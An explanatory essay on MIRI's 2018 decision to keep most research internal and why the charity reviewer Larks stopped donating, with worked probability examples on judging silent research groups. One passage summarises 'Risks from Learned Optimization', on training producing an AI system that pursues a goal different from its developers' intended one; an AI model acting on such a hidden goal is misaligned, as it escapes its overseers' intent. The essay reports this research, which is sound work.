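# How donors and reviewers responded to MIRI's nondisclosure policy, 2018 to 2020

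## What did MIRI decide to stop publishing, and why?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. For much of the 2010s its researchers worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of how to get AI systems that are more capable than people to pursue the goals their makers intend. (Its work has since changed, and MIRI (2025) described two teams working towards an international stop to the race for superintelligence.) In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results internal. It depended on donations, so its supporters had to decide whether to fund research they could not read.

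MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists 745 contributors for 2017. They included Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; a few professional poker players; and Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker in AI safety during these years. Many MIRI donors came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. They discussed the policy mostly on two websites: LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky started, and the EA Forum, the movement's discussion board. A pseudonymous reviewer called Larks, who posted a yearly comparison of AI safety charities there, stopped giving to MIRI because of the policy.

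### The policy and its dates

MIRI (2018) set out the policy on 22 November in a post titled *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Several staff members wrote parts of it, and Nate Soares, the executive director, signed it. Soares wrote that most results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", and he expected such decisions to be based, usually, on a specific benefit to safety. MIRI called this policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Four days later, MIRI (2018) sent out a newsletter that led with the post and opened the yearly fundraiser, so donors saw the policy and the request for money together.

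Much of what MIRI now withheld belonged to a line of research it had started in 2017. Its older programme, agent foundations, is mathematical work on how reasoning agents operate. In the newer work, staff built software to test their intuitions about the same kind of problem. One aim was to replace gradient descent with a new basis for optimisation that was designed from the start to be transparent. Gradient descent is the step-by-step adjustment by which today's neural networks learn. Soares also said the team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. MIRI disclosed little else, because it did not plan to share the technical details any time soon.

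The policy's scope was a little unclear even at the time. Soares applied it to most of MIRI's research, but in its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2018) seemed to tie it to the new directions in particular. A donor who read only the appeal could have expected a narrower change.

There is also some confusion about when the policy began. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later dated the first announcement to April 2017. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), from that month, contains an early version of the policy. MIRI planned to explore some very preliminary safety ideas that year and keep that work out of public view "at least through late 2017". In the autumn, it would reconsider how much effort the work deserved and whether to move projects back to the public side. At the end of 2017, Larks understood that MIRI would do secret research largely in addition to its existing programmes, which seems a fair reading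 of what MIRI had written. The November 2018 rule, by contrast, had no end date and covered most results.

The exception grew in between. MIRI (2017) told donors that December about its new research avenues. It also listed "research closure" among the features of a project fit to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people can. It set this standard for future AGI developers and was not describing itself. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) already left out any work that staff did not expect to make public soon. Six days after Soares' post, MIRI described a policy it had been "increasingly adopting" since early 2017. Both accounts of the dates are therefore partly right, because MIRI disclosed a limited, provisional kind of secrecy in April 2017 but did not tell donors until November 2018 that secrecy had become the default.

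### Why MIRI wanted to publish less

Soares' case depends on an unusual idea of what MIRI's research was for. He called the aim deconfusion, meaning making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A ten-year-old who asks how eight plus infinity can still be infinity is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. Soares was no longer confused by the age of twenty, because he could learn the coherent concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. MIRI hoped to work out such concepts for words like "optimisation" and "alignment", so that whoever eventually built AGI would understand the problem clearly.

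On that view, early results are of little use to anyone else. Soares compared MIRI's current work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations. MIRI's published theories had found few users. Machine learning researchers, for instance, had no practical use for logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Soares also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their purpose, and he concluded that these readers were not getting much out of the papers.

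He also thought there was no time to waste. MIRI regarded AGI as a likely cause of existential catastrophe, and many of its staff found the recent pace of machine learning alarming. Explaining half-formed ideas, or defending them to a wide audience, took time from research. This was at least a change of emphasis from April 2017, when MIRI had also counted the time needed to write up results as a reason for secrecy but had added that the benefits of writing would often outweigh it.

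MIRI's other worry was that its ideas might help people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. People in the field use the term "infohazard" for true information that could cause harm if it spread. Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain the difficulty.

Interval arithmetic is the harmless case. Computers store many numbers with small rounding errors. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and every operation then returns bounds too. For example, the square root of a number between 4 and 9 lies between 2 and 3. The bounds guarantee that the error is no larger than assumed. They don't make the calculation faster, and discovering the method carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications on which modern AI runs. If a theory of alignment turned out like this, Soares wanted MIRI to spread it as widely as possible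 once it was clear enough to explain, so that the people building AI would adopt it.

Researchers came to machine learning through probability and statistics, and they still think about their algorithms in those terms. This is true even though probability theory cannot by itself identify pictures of cats, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. A theory of alignment that was as widely useful might, years later, help people with no interest in safety find new ways to make AI more capable. MIRI could not tell in advance whether it would find a theory of that kind, so Soares argued for caution and for delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

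Soares argued that results with no use to outsiders today could still be too risky to release, because they can lead to other ideas five or ten years later. He cited the general history of deep scientific results turning out to have unexpected uses, but no MIRI paper that had already advanced AI capabilities, so a sceptic could reasonably think the risk small.

Soares's view of timing is less clear. The worry about spillover matters most if AGI is far away, and he accepted that a new theory would have little chance to influence capabilities research if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI. The argument from haste is strongest if AGI is near. Staff disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and Soares was unwilling to commit to a course that was safe only if it was near. The policy makes most sense as a hedge across both possibilities, and a donor who was confident about either one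 would have found part of the case rather weak.

Soares also argued that nondisclosure made it easier for researchers to explore new ideas. He reported that many of them, knowing that alignment work lies close to capabilities work, flinched away from ideas whose side effects they had not yet thought through. MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would leave without a slow approval process and the active support of all present. Researchers said they thought more freely there and brainstormed more widely. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers only when someone proposed to release it.

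The evidence here consists of self-reports from Soares and others at MIRI. MIRI offered no comparison of what the open and closed sessions produced. Still, the inhibition Soares described fits MIRI's earlier habits. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled in the same post that the group had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before publishing it.

The policy broke with custom in computer science, where researchers routinely post their papers online, often before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called it the most extreme reaction yet to worries about openness. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios that it seemed useful for one organisation to have taken the step, if only to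 generate data about the consequences.

### The costs MIRI admitted

MIRI did not pretend that secrecy was free. Soares expected the costs to be substantial and listed five:

- MIRI would have a harder time attracting new researchers and judging them, since it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's latest insights.
- MIRI would get less useful criticism from visitors and outside scholars.
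- Prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support, so money would be harder to raise.
- Keeping secrets would bring social costs and extra administration.

His plan for the recruitment problem included internships and workshops for computer scientists. He was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, although he considered the loss of collaboration with outsiders who cared about the same problems a real drawback. He wrote that MIRI would probably bear the other drawbacks in full, including those for donors. The announcement gave supporters no other way to check on the unpublished work, such as a panel of trusted readers or a summary of results that MIRI could safely release.

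Soares said these costs were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier for most of its research, but two things had since changed. MIRI had once put a good deal of effort into persuading the wider field to take AI risk seriously, which is hard to do without publishing. By 2018 Soares believed such outreach made up a large majority of the world's safety-motivated research activity, and that MIRI was better suited to working on the core problems directly. Money also constrained MIRI less than before, though it was still somewhat limiting. In the appeal that followed, MIRI reported enough reserves for about a year and a half of planned spending. Earlier donations had therefore helped MIRI adopt a policy that made it harder for donors to assess. Overall, Soares expected the policy to speed up research significantly.

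He presented these reasons as his own thinking about the decision, and did not claim that they would lead every rational person in his position to the same choice.

### What MIRI still published

MIRI continued to publish some of its work on agent foundations. The main text was *Embedded Agency*, a sequence of posts that MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski had completed by the time the fundraiser opened. Textbook models of decision-making place the agent outside its environment, like a player looking down at a board. Garrabrant and Demski asked what changes when the agent is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and has to reason about itself. They divided the subject into four problems, which MIRI also used to track its progress.

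At the start of 2018 Garrabrant had forecast how much progress MIRI would make on each problem, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) gives his verdict on the published work:

| Area | The problem | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Working out what would follow from each choice an agent could make | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | Modelling a world that is larger than the agent and contains it | 3 | 1 |
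| Robust delegation | Building a capable agent that one can trust with a task | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | Keeping the parts of a system from working at cross purposes | 2 | 2 |
| Other | Work outside these areas or across them | 2 | 2 |

The largest public result in decision theory was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players incur a penalty if they model each other. MIRI called the year's public results interesting but not groundbreaking, and warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress, since more of the research had ended up private than Garrabrant expected. A low score might mean that a problem had proved hard, or only that the better work on it was private. MIRI registered no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose, so donors lost a yearly test of its judgement as well as access to many of the results.

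In its 2018 appeal, MIRI had told donors that two larger papers were on the way. One, by Soares, was about whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. Soares had solved the original version of that problem but was no longer putting much time into writing papers, and MIRI still listed the paper as forthcoming at the end of May 2019. The other, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, began to appear in instalments that spring. It is about the possibility that training produces an AI system that itself pursues a goal, and that this goal differs from the one its developers trained it towards. By December 2019 MIRI was recommending it to newcomers as an introduction to the field.

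The paper is only partial evidence of what MIRI could do, because just one of its five authors, Garrabrant, was on MIRI's research staff. Evan Hubinger had been an intern, and Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse were outside collaborators. Hubinger joined MIRI later in 2019. He announced the move in *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, and a reader was quick to welcome the news that he would keep writing in public.

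## Why did Larks stop donating to MIRI?

Larks had donated to MIRI for many years but stopped within weeks of the November 2018 announcement. He accepted much of the case for secrecy, but he chose charities by reading what they had produced, and MIRI would no longer show him most of its work.

### How the charity comparisons worked

Larks began writing yearly charity comparisons in 2016, each covering roughly the previous twelve months. He read the organisations' published papers, wrote a short critical summary of each paper, and compared each organisation's output with its budget to estimate how much research donors were getting for their money. He had a background in institutional investment and likened the job to a securities analyst's. He used no scoring formula and admitted in 2018 that he had once again failed to "reduce charity selection to a science".

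Larks also estimated each organisation's runway, meaning how long its reserves would last. For the 2019 comparison, he divided cash and pledged funding by the next year's budget. MIRI had $9.35 million and planned to spend $6.8 million in 2020, which gives about 1.4 years. He considered donations less urgent when an organisation had a long runway. He also worried that an organisation with large reserves could "go rogue", because it no longer had to convince donors of its value.

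Larks relied mostly on public evidence. He argued that inside information favours people the reviewer knows, and that readers can't check it. He accepted that he would miss important facts this way, and told anyone who wanted inside information to look elsewhere. He also put more weight on an organisation's past results than on personal impressions of talent. In 2019 he wrote that many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to look for someone very clever who "gets it" and then back that person. He saw some merit in this but thought it probably sent too much money to skilled talkers and to the funders' friends.

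Larks thought it was right that this approach is hard on new organisations, which have no results to show. He thought people with close knowledge of a young group should fund it first, and strangers should fund it later, once they can verify signs of its quality. He took the model from startups that grow into public companies. By that standard, MIRI was moving in the wrong direction in 2018. It was one of the oldest organisations in the field, but it was asking strangers for the kind of trust that a startup asks of people who know the founders.

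The method has a weakness that matters for MIRI in particular. Larks credited work in the year it appeared and hoped that output did not vary too much from year to year. A team that spent five years on one large mathematical result would appear unproductive for the first four.

### His ties to MIRI and his readership

Larks disclosed that he had been a summer fellow at MIRI when it was still called the Singularity Institute. He had friends there and at most of the organisations competing with it for donations, and said he had no financial ties beyond his own giving. He sent MIRI a draft of the section about it before posting, and thanked its staff for being very generous with their time. His decision is therefore hard to attribute to hostility or to ignorance of MIRI's aims.

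People well beyond Larks' own circle read his comparisons. The EA Forum awarded the 2018 edition a prize, and LessWrong's moderators promoted the 2019 edition to their curated list. In *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander told readers who cared about AI safety to skip to Larks' conclusions, and linked to the donation page of Larks' top choice for those who didn't want to read even that much. The 2020 edition prompted a response, *reflections on larks 2020 ai alignment literature review*, whose writer was deeply impressed by the volume of the work. This doesn't show how much money people donated on Larks' advice, but a donor looking for an independent opinion of MIRI would quite likely have found his.

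Alexander, a well-informed supporter, reached the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In his guide, he described MIRI as secretive, with little for outsiders to evaluate. He thought a gift would probably depend on whether MIRI had won the donor's "social trust", and said it had won his.

### An earlier warning

Larks had found MIRI difficult to assess even before the policy. In the 2017 comparison, he described its agent foundations work as technical, abstract and rarely applicable in the near term, so outsiders could not easily judge its quality. Supporting it required considerable belief in MIRI's long-term vision.

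When Larks asked MIRI for its main achievements of 2017, it pointed him to posts on its own research forum. Some posed and solved a problem about game players who need stable models of one another. He found the posts interesting but regarded them as work in progress, and decided to wait for proper papers before giving credit. Several of the papers MIRI did publish seemed to him to be clearer explanations of older results. He acknowledged that on published papers alone, 2017 looked like a weak year after 2016, but that a reader who also counted the forum posts might conclude that MIRI's research was speeding up.

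Larks warned that if MIRI continued its nondisclosure policy, it might produce a lot of valuable work that was "increasingly illegible from the outside", which would be bad for potential funders and for people who wanted to enter the field. He still thought well of the organisation. He called its work a "long-shot bet" on MIRI's own view of the strategic landscape, but "basically irreplaceable" given that view, because few people elsewhere would do this research if MIRI did not.

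The policy therefore made an existing problem much worse. In 2017 Larks could at least read the forum posts and judge their value.

### The argument in 2018

Larks did not object to secrecy in itself. He thought there was a strong case against openness in research that makes AI more capable, and he gave no credit to projects that aimed to "democratise" AI. He also thought researchers should keep safety research secret if it contained an infohazard.

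Donors are in an awkward position whichever rule they adopt. If they refuse to fund anything they cannot read, researchers who need money have a reason to publish early, even when they believe their ideas are dangerous. But if donors fund secret work on trust, anyone can claim to have important results that must stay hidden, and donors risk being "taken advantage of by charlatans". Larks even wondered whether it was wise to tell people that somebody else was doing secret research.

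Larks then applied this to MIRI, starting with the points in its favour. He did not want donors to push anyone into disclosing prematurely, and he shared Soares' worry that researchers might otherwise avoid risky ideas. He thought MIRI was in just the kind of situation where one would expect extreme secrecy to be necessary. If secret research was a necessary step towards saving the world, somebody had to do it, and he could not name a group that was clearly much better suited.

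Against this, he listed other reasons an organisation might publish nothing: it might have produced nothing worth publishing, its staff might enjoy fooling themselves "into thinking we have exciting secrets", or they might be doing something wrong and not want to be caught. Larks had no evidence that any of these was true of MIRI, but his argument does not depend on it, because a productive secret team and an unproductive one look much the same to a donor who sees no results.

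Larks's last objection was that hiding the best work could weaken the field by making it look unproductive to talented newcomers. In his general model of how AI safety would succeed, researchers find and solve interesting problems, the solutions bring credibility and prestige, and these attract more people, who solve more problems. A solution kept inside MIRI may still be useful to MIRI, but it attracts no one. This objection applies only if the hidden work is good, while the worry about abuse applies if it is bad, so a donor who did not know which was true had a reason to hesitate either way.

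Larks also remembered that in 2010 MIRI had decided, for similar reasons, not to publish something. As far as he knew, MIRI had never released the material, and he thought people there might have forgotten it. This is one recollection without details, but it illustrates how secrecy could do harm even if everyone acted in good faith.

Larks overstated how little MIRI had published. He wrote that it had put out "essentially nothing" in 2018, apart from exceptions he then discussed. These included a debate between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, an accessible account of some results about logical induction, and *Embedded Agency*, which Larks liked as an explanation but thought would offer little new to anyone who had worked through MIRI's earlier papers. His claim is fairer if it refers to finished, original research, which was what he had counted the year before.

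### Three ways to make secrecy safe for donors

Larks considered whether something other than published papers could give donors enough assurance.

One possibility Larks considered was for the secret research to be done by "impeccably deontologically moral people" whose moral code donors understood and trusted. Such people follow moral rules, such as a rule against deceiving donors, even when breaking them seems likely to do more good. Larks did not explain why he wanted this kind of morality, but presumably he was concerned that someone who believes their work may save the world, and who judges actions only by their results, could easily justify misleading donors. He did not think MIRI's staff met the standard. He added that many other organisations would fail it too, so this was a criticism of MIRI only if one had expected better of it. Even perfect honesty would not fully solve the problem,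 because honest people can be wrong about the value of their own work.

Another possibility was for major donors to read the unpublished research and vouch for it. Small donors could then rely on their approval, or MIRI could decide that it no longer needed small donors. This looks like the most promising of his suggestions, because a competent reader could detect failure and self-deception as well as fraud. Larks did not reject it. He simply had no sign that MIRI was doing it, and joked that if it was, its success in hiding the arrangement from him was perhaps reassuring. (What the large funders actually saw is a separate matter.)

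He also asked, but did not explore, whether MIRI's employees might leak news of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas secret. Such leaks could help with deliberate abuse, but a team that had sincerely convinced itself that a poor idea was valuable would have no wrongdoing to report.

### The decisions of 2018 and 2019

Larks published his donation decisions in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. He wanted readers to reach their own conclusions before they decoded his.

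In 2018 Larks wrote that he had supported MIRI for its groundbreaking and hard-to-replace work, but "cannot in good faith do so this year given their lack of disclosure". He added that MIRI already had large reserves and a larger budget than any other organisation, except perhaps Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at UC Berkeley, and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a very small group that studies several threats to humanity. He also planned to reward individual researchers for useful work they had already done.

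In his 2019 decision, Larks repeated the sentence about disclosure almost word for word. He still mentioned MIRI's large budget but no longer mentioned its reserves. He said that his opinion of the policy had not changed significantly, and much of his discussion was the same, though shorter. He dropped the proposals about major donors and leaks and kept only the one about integrity.

Larks added that MIRI's researchers appeared intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed their work was important. But history offered many examples of "talented reclusive teams spending years working on pointless stuff in splendid isolation". This shifted the emphasis from fraud to honest failure, which seems to me the more plausible worry about a group whose staff Larks knew and respected.

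By then, Larks also had a concrete example of MIRI's isolation. Two academic philosophers had criticised functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how a rational agent should choose. Larks thought most of their objections were misplaced, but the philosophers convinced him that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they were attacking. He suspected that secrecy had made this isolation worse. MIRI asked him to mention, in its defence, that *The Journal of Philosophy* had recently accepted one of its papers on decision theory. The misunderstanding concerned work MIRI had published, so the example shows how useful outside critics could be, but not that the policy caused the error.

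MIRI had better public results in 2019. Larks called *Risks from Learned Optimization* an excellent paper and thought MIRI's workshops for computer scientists were very valuable, but neither changed his decision. He wanted results he could inspect, and he gave little weight to MIRI's admission that progress had been slower than expected, because he believed that differences between such self-reports mostly reflect how optimistic or "salesy" an organisation is.

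### Was it the secrecy or the money?

Larks gave financial reasons as well as the lack of disclosure, so it is worth asking whether he would have stopped anyway. His figures for MIRI and CHAI allow a rough test:

| Charity comparison | MIRI's budget for the next year | MIRI's runway | CHAI's budget for the next year | CHAI's runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $4.8 million | 1.5 years | $3 million | 2 years |
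| 2019 | $6.8 million | 1.4 years | $2.15 million | 2.2 years |
| 2020 | $6.5 million | 2.1 years | $2.2 million | 1.8 years |

The runway figures are rough, and those for 2018 are not strictly comparable, since MIRI supplied its own and Larks estimated CHAI's from its accounts. Even so, reserves cannot have been decisive, because he chose the organisation with the longer runway in both 2018 and 2019. He acknowledged in 2019 that CHAI's cash might make a gift less urgent, and that much of its research addressed nearer-term problems that interested him less. He gave anyway, because he was impressed by its output and saw few other chances to fund technical safety work. Location does not explain the choice either, since Larks mildly preferred groups outside the Bay Area and both MIRI and CHAI were in Berkeley.

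MIRI's budget is a more plausible reason. Its spending had risen from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $6 million in 2019, and its planned budget for 2020 was roughly three times CHAI's. Larks compared output with cost, so he would have expected much more from MIRI. But this reason depends partly on the secrecy, because a large budget might have seemed reasonable if he could have read a large body of strong research. Since he couldn't, higher spending made MIRI's output look worse relative to its cost.

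Larks's treatment of GCRI also suggests that disclosure mattered. GCRI's output fell in 2019, when it had meant to expand, but Larks still planned to give in case the drop was only a matter of timing. He could see the disappointing results and decide to be patient. GCRI also cost much less, at about $250,000 a year, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison with CHAI. MIRI's nondisclosure seems to have been the main reason Larks stopped donating, as he himself said, and he wanted more evidence because MIRI was larger.

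### The view in 2020 and 2021

By the 2020 comparison, Larks had shortened his argument. He wrote that there were some strong arguments for the policy but that it made MIRI very difficult for him to evaluate, and that many MIRI researchers published little or nothing. He also reviewed three forum posts by MIRI staff that he considered insightful. Hubinger surveyed eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, Garrabrant offered a new mathematical way to describe agents, and Demski set out an alternative to the standard account of how evidence should change beliefs.

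Larks also reported a count by Riedel and Deibel that ranked MIRI third for citations in technical AI safety between 2016 and 2020. That was a respectable result for a secretive organisation, but the period began well before the nondisclosure policy, so the count is a poor measure of the undisclosed work.

Larks explained his decision in a warmer tone than before. He wrote that MIRI seemed to have good people and a good track record, and that the small amount it released was strong. But he could not endorse funding a large organisation "without tangible evidence for many years". MIRI's runway was now longer than CHAI's, but he did not mention this. He planned significant gifts to CHAI and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants from donations by EA supporters, and probably one to a charity that supports academic research groups.

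The fund also made an anonymous grant that year, to a PhD student, worth roughly 3% of its total. Larks was a little concerned, because anonymity made it harder for donors to oversee the fund, but he was fairly confident that the grant was a decent one. The managers had described its purpose, reported no conflicts of interest and brought in an additional outside reviewer. He gave to the fund again in 2021, explaining that its public disclosure had been weak but that it had shared adequate information with him privately. He evidently accepted confidentiality when the secret was small or when he had some way to check it.

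Larks did not give to MIRI in 2021 either. MIRI had announced in December 2020 that the research it began in 2017 had been disappointing. Larks wrote that this did not significantly change his opinion, since he had never given the secret programme much credit.

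## Can donors fairly judge research they cannot read?

Larks' decision drew few direct responses at first. The comments on his 2018 comparison on the EA Forum were mostly about other matters, such as one group's views on suffering, a Cambridge centre's publications, and whether bias in AI systems deserved more attention. In the one exchange relevant to MIRI, a reader argued that a charity with a single annual fundraiser needs more than a year of reserves, because otherwise it comes close to bankruptcy once a year. Larks agreed that eighteen months might be a more reasonable threshold. MIRI had reported reserves of about that size, so this weakened one of his secondary reasons for not giving but did not affect his objection to the lack of disclosure.

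The main argument came a year later, under the LessWrong copy of the 2019 comparison.

### Early reactions to the announcement

LessWrong readers had already discussed the policy in November 2018, in the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to Soares' announcement. They mostly considered it from a researcher's point of view. Ben Pace found the case for working in private convincing and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of isolation with giving him confidence in his ability. Pace still thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building the field. David Manheim recognised the problem of researchers censoring their own thoughts. He wrote that people in biosecurity avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain threats in case they give someone ideas, and that separating thought from discussion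 in this way has a real downside.

Other readers worried about what outsiders would lose. Donald Hobson pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years were probably preparing by reading its existing work. He suggested that MIRI post even rough notes once it was confident they were safe. A reader called TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit what AI agents do, expected that spending time rediscovering things MIRI already knew would be frustrating.

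John Maxwell argued for several independent safety teams, by analogy with NASA's practice of having three teams write the same software. Separate teams are unlikely to overlook the same flaw. Secrecy might help keep teams independent, but nobody can combine their ideas or choose the best one without eventually seeing the work. Maxwell also thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimisation" to mean both finding the highest or lowest value of a function and an agent's efforts to change the world to suit its preferences. He could make this criticism because Soares had publicly explained MIRI's thinking.

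Nobody in the discussion asked how a donor should judge the unpublished work. This may be partly because the moderator habryka wanted to keep requests for donations off the site's front page, though he was happy for people to discuss MIRI's ideas there.

### A supporter's reasons for trusting MIRI

The longest reply to the 2019 comparison came from a reader who had endorsed donating to MIRI for several years and still did. This supporter was not worried that MIRI would abuse secrecy in its research. They had never relied much on its papers, most of which they found confusing. They trusted MIRI because its general view of AI seemed sensible to them and had led it to recognise AI as a threat to human survival. *Embedded Agency* made them feel for the first time that they understood what the technical work was about.

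This is a reasonable basis for trust, but it depended on openness more than the supporter acknowledged. The supporter knew MIRI's general view because its staff had explained it publicly and at length, including in *Embedded Agency*. Someone who came across MIRI in 2019 would have had less new material from which to form the same opinion. An organization can also be right that a problem is important and still make little progress on it.

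The supporter did not think MIRI was using secrecy to cover up failure, since it had been cautious even when it had real results. It spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction. This is fairly good evidence, because MIRI eventually published the work and outsiders could see that it was substantial. The supporter also cited an unpublished result on agents trusting their successors, which Soares had found under the new approach, but this is weaker evidence because the supporter had to take Soares' word for it.

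They also found it funny that Larks worried in one paragraph that MIRI might have no good research, and in the next that it was hiding the best research in the field. The two worries are consistent, but a donor can't give both full weight. If there is a 40% chance that the hidden work is good, the donor should multiply the harm from hiding good work by 0.4 and the harm from wasting money on bad work by 0.6.

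Larks and the supporter also disagreed about MIRI's statement that its progress in 2019 had been slower than expected. Larks had largely discounted it, while the supporter would have been more worried by a report that everything was going well. Both reactions are sensible, but for different comparisons. Larks was comparing organisations, and their differences in temperament could easily outweigh their differences in results. The supporter used the reports to follow MIRI from year to year, and MIRI's temperament presumably changed less than its results over that time.

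Without that statement, the supporter would have felt they had to plan as if this large part of MIRI didn't exist. They feared learning after five years that the staff had long ago come to think the research was doomed. They also thought secrecy was bad for recruitment and, at the time, "pretty bad from the perspective of public discourse". They wanted MIRI to write up a few clear results. The supporter and Larks agreed about many of the policy's drawbacks and differed mainly over how much evidence a donor needs.

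### How much did outsiders check MIRI's work before 2018?

The supporter's one claim that can be tested against the record was that outsiders had not checked MIRI's work much more when it was open. They said that most of academia and industry had no interest in it. A few people on LessWrong did engage, including Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong, but Christiano and Dai were basically saying that they didn't see why the approach would work. The supporter doubted that either would go on to prove that it would fail, and so thought MIRI would lose little criticism through nondisclosure.

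Another reader objected that Open Philanthropy had evaluated MIRI. Its 2016 review, done with the help of technical advisers, was harsh. Open Philanthropy compared the work it covered to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers disagreed about whether solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would help with the risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy later made a larger grant, and both readers recalled that it did so because it liked the logical induction paper.

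This seems to me the best evidence against the supporter's claim. Few outsiders were checking MIRI's work, but one of them was Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker in the field, and it became more favourable after MIRI published a strong result. Donors without the time or training to read the paper could take some guidance from that. The supporter replied that Open Philanthropy's opinion had never been a major factor for them, which is fair enough, but other donors may well have relied on it. If MIRI had found logical induction in 2019, it might have kept the result private.

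People who read the papers still disagreed about them. One donor, who first gave to MIRI in late 2016 after several conversations with its researchers over about three years, thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair. The donor knew mathematics doctoral students at Oxford and found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented of them, but the review seemed to imply a much lower standard. The donor suspected that the reviewers had concentrated on solutions and given too little credit for stating the problems mathematically. A paper on the foundations of game theory had also impressed the donor, but the review left it out, perhaps because one of its authors was advising Open Philanthropy.

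Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in technical AI safety, thought there was about a 10% chance that MIRI's core agenda, which he called highly reliable agent design, would be very helpful. A 10% chance of helping to prevent human extinction could still be worth a lot of money. In late 2016, MIRI had pointed donors to Dewey as one of several outsiders who considered it a good place to give.

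Dewey could also question MIRI directly, but even that did not settle his questions. In one forum discussion, MIRI explained why it worked on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Any AI system that reasons realistically about the world will have to deal with it, and MIRI expected that understanding this reasoning would help people keep such systems pursuing the right goals. The answer confused Dewey because MIRI had just described its approach as focusing on types of failure that are easy to foresee, yet here MIRI seemed to him to be deliberately not using concrete failures to choose its problems.

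In a 2016 discussion with the new donor, a MIRI board member had offered an explanation for this sort of difficulty. The board member said that research starts as a vague idea in one person's mind, becomes an intuition that a few colleagues can share, then becomes something that many people in the field read without agreeing on its value, and finally becomes clear work that everyone in the field recognises as valuable. The board member thought that nothing in AI safety had reached the last stage, and that researchers who had to satisfy funders might choose problems because they were easy to explain.

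The donor agreed with much of this but defended the effort to be clear. People who try to explain an idea often discover that they don't understand it, so explaining can improve the research even if no funder reads the result. The donor suspected that MIRI put too little effort into explaining its ideas. Another reader had been to a MIRI workshop on decision theory and could describe some of the ideas fairly easily at a party, but got lost when trying to write them down. This reader thought a great deal of what MIRI knew was folklore.

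MIRI's work was therefore hard for outsiders to judge long before most of it was secret. The supporter was right that publication had led to little useful checking, but the policy made such checking much less likely.

### What a year without papers tells a donor

A made-up example shows how secrecy changes what a donor can learn. Its numbers are not estimates for MIRI. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 40% chance that a research group is productive, and the group then publishes no papers for a year.

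| The group's policy | Chance of no papers if productive | Chance of no papers if unproductive | Donor's estimate after the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally publishes | 10% | 70% | 9% |
| Normally keeps results internal | 90% | 95% | 39% |

An example with 100 such groups, 40 productive and 60 unproductive, shows where the last column comes from. If they normally publish, 4 of the productive groups and 42 of the unproductive ones will have a year without papers, so only 4 of the 46 silent groups, or about 9%, are productive. If they normally keep their results internal, 36 productive and 57 unproductive groups will have a year without papers, so 36 of the 93 silent groups, or about 39%, are productive.

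A year without papers is a serious warning about a group that normally publishes, but it means almost nothing for a secretive one. This helps MIRI's defenders, since it would be a mistake to treat a secretive group's silence as a sign of failure. But it also supports Larks, because donors can no longer use silence as a warning. If each year is independent of the last, five silent years would lower the estimate for the secretive group only to 34%, while two would lower it to about 1% for a group that normally publishes.

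The result also depends heavily on the donor's initial estimate. After a silent year from the secretive group, a donor who started at 70% will drop only to 69%, and one who started at 20% only to 19%. Ordinarily, two such donors could expect new papers, or the lack of them, to bring their views closer together. Here they could both reasonably keep disagreeing for years.

A donor might also learn something from the decision to become secretive. If unproductive groups were twice as likely as productive ones to adopt such a policy, the announcement alone should lower the donor's estimate of the chance that MIRI is productive from 40% to 25%. Larks' list of bad reasons for publishing nothing supports making some adjustment, but MIRI's long hesitation over logical induction supports a smaller one.

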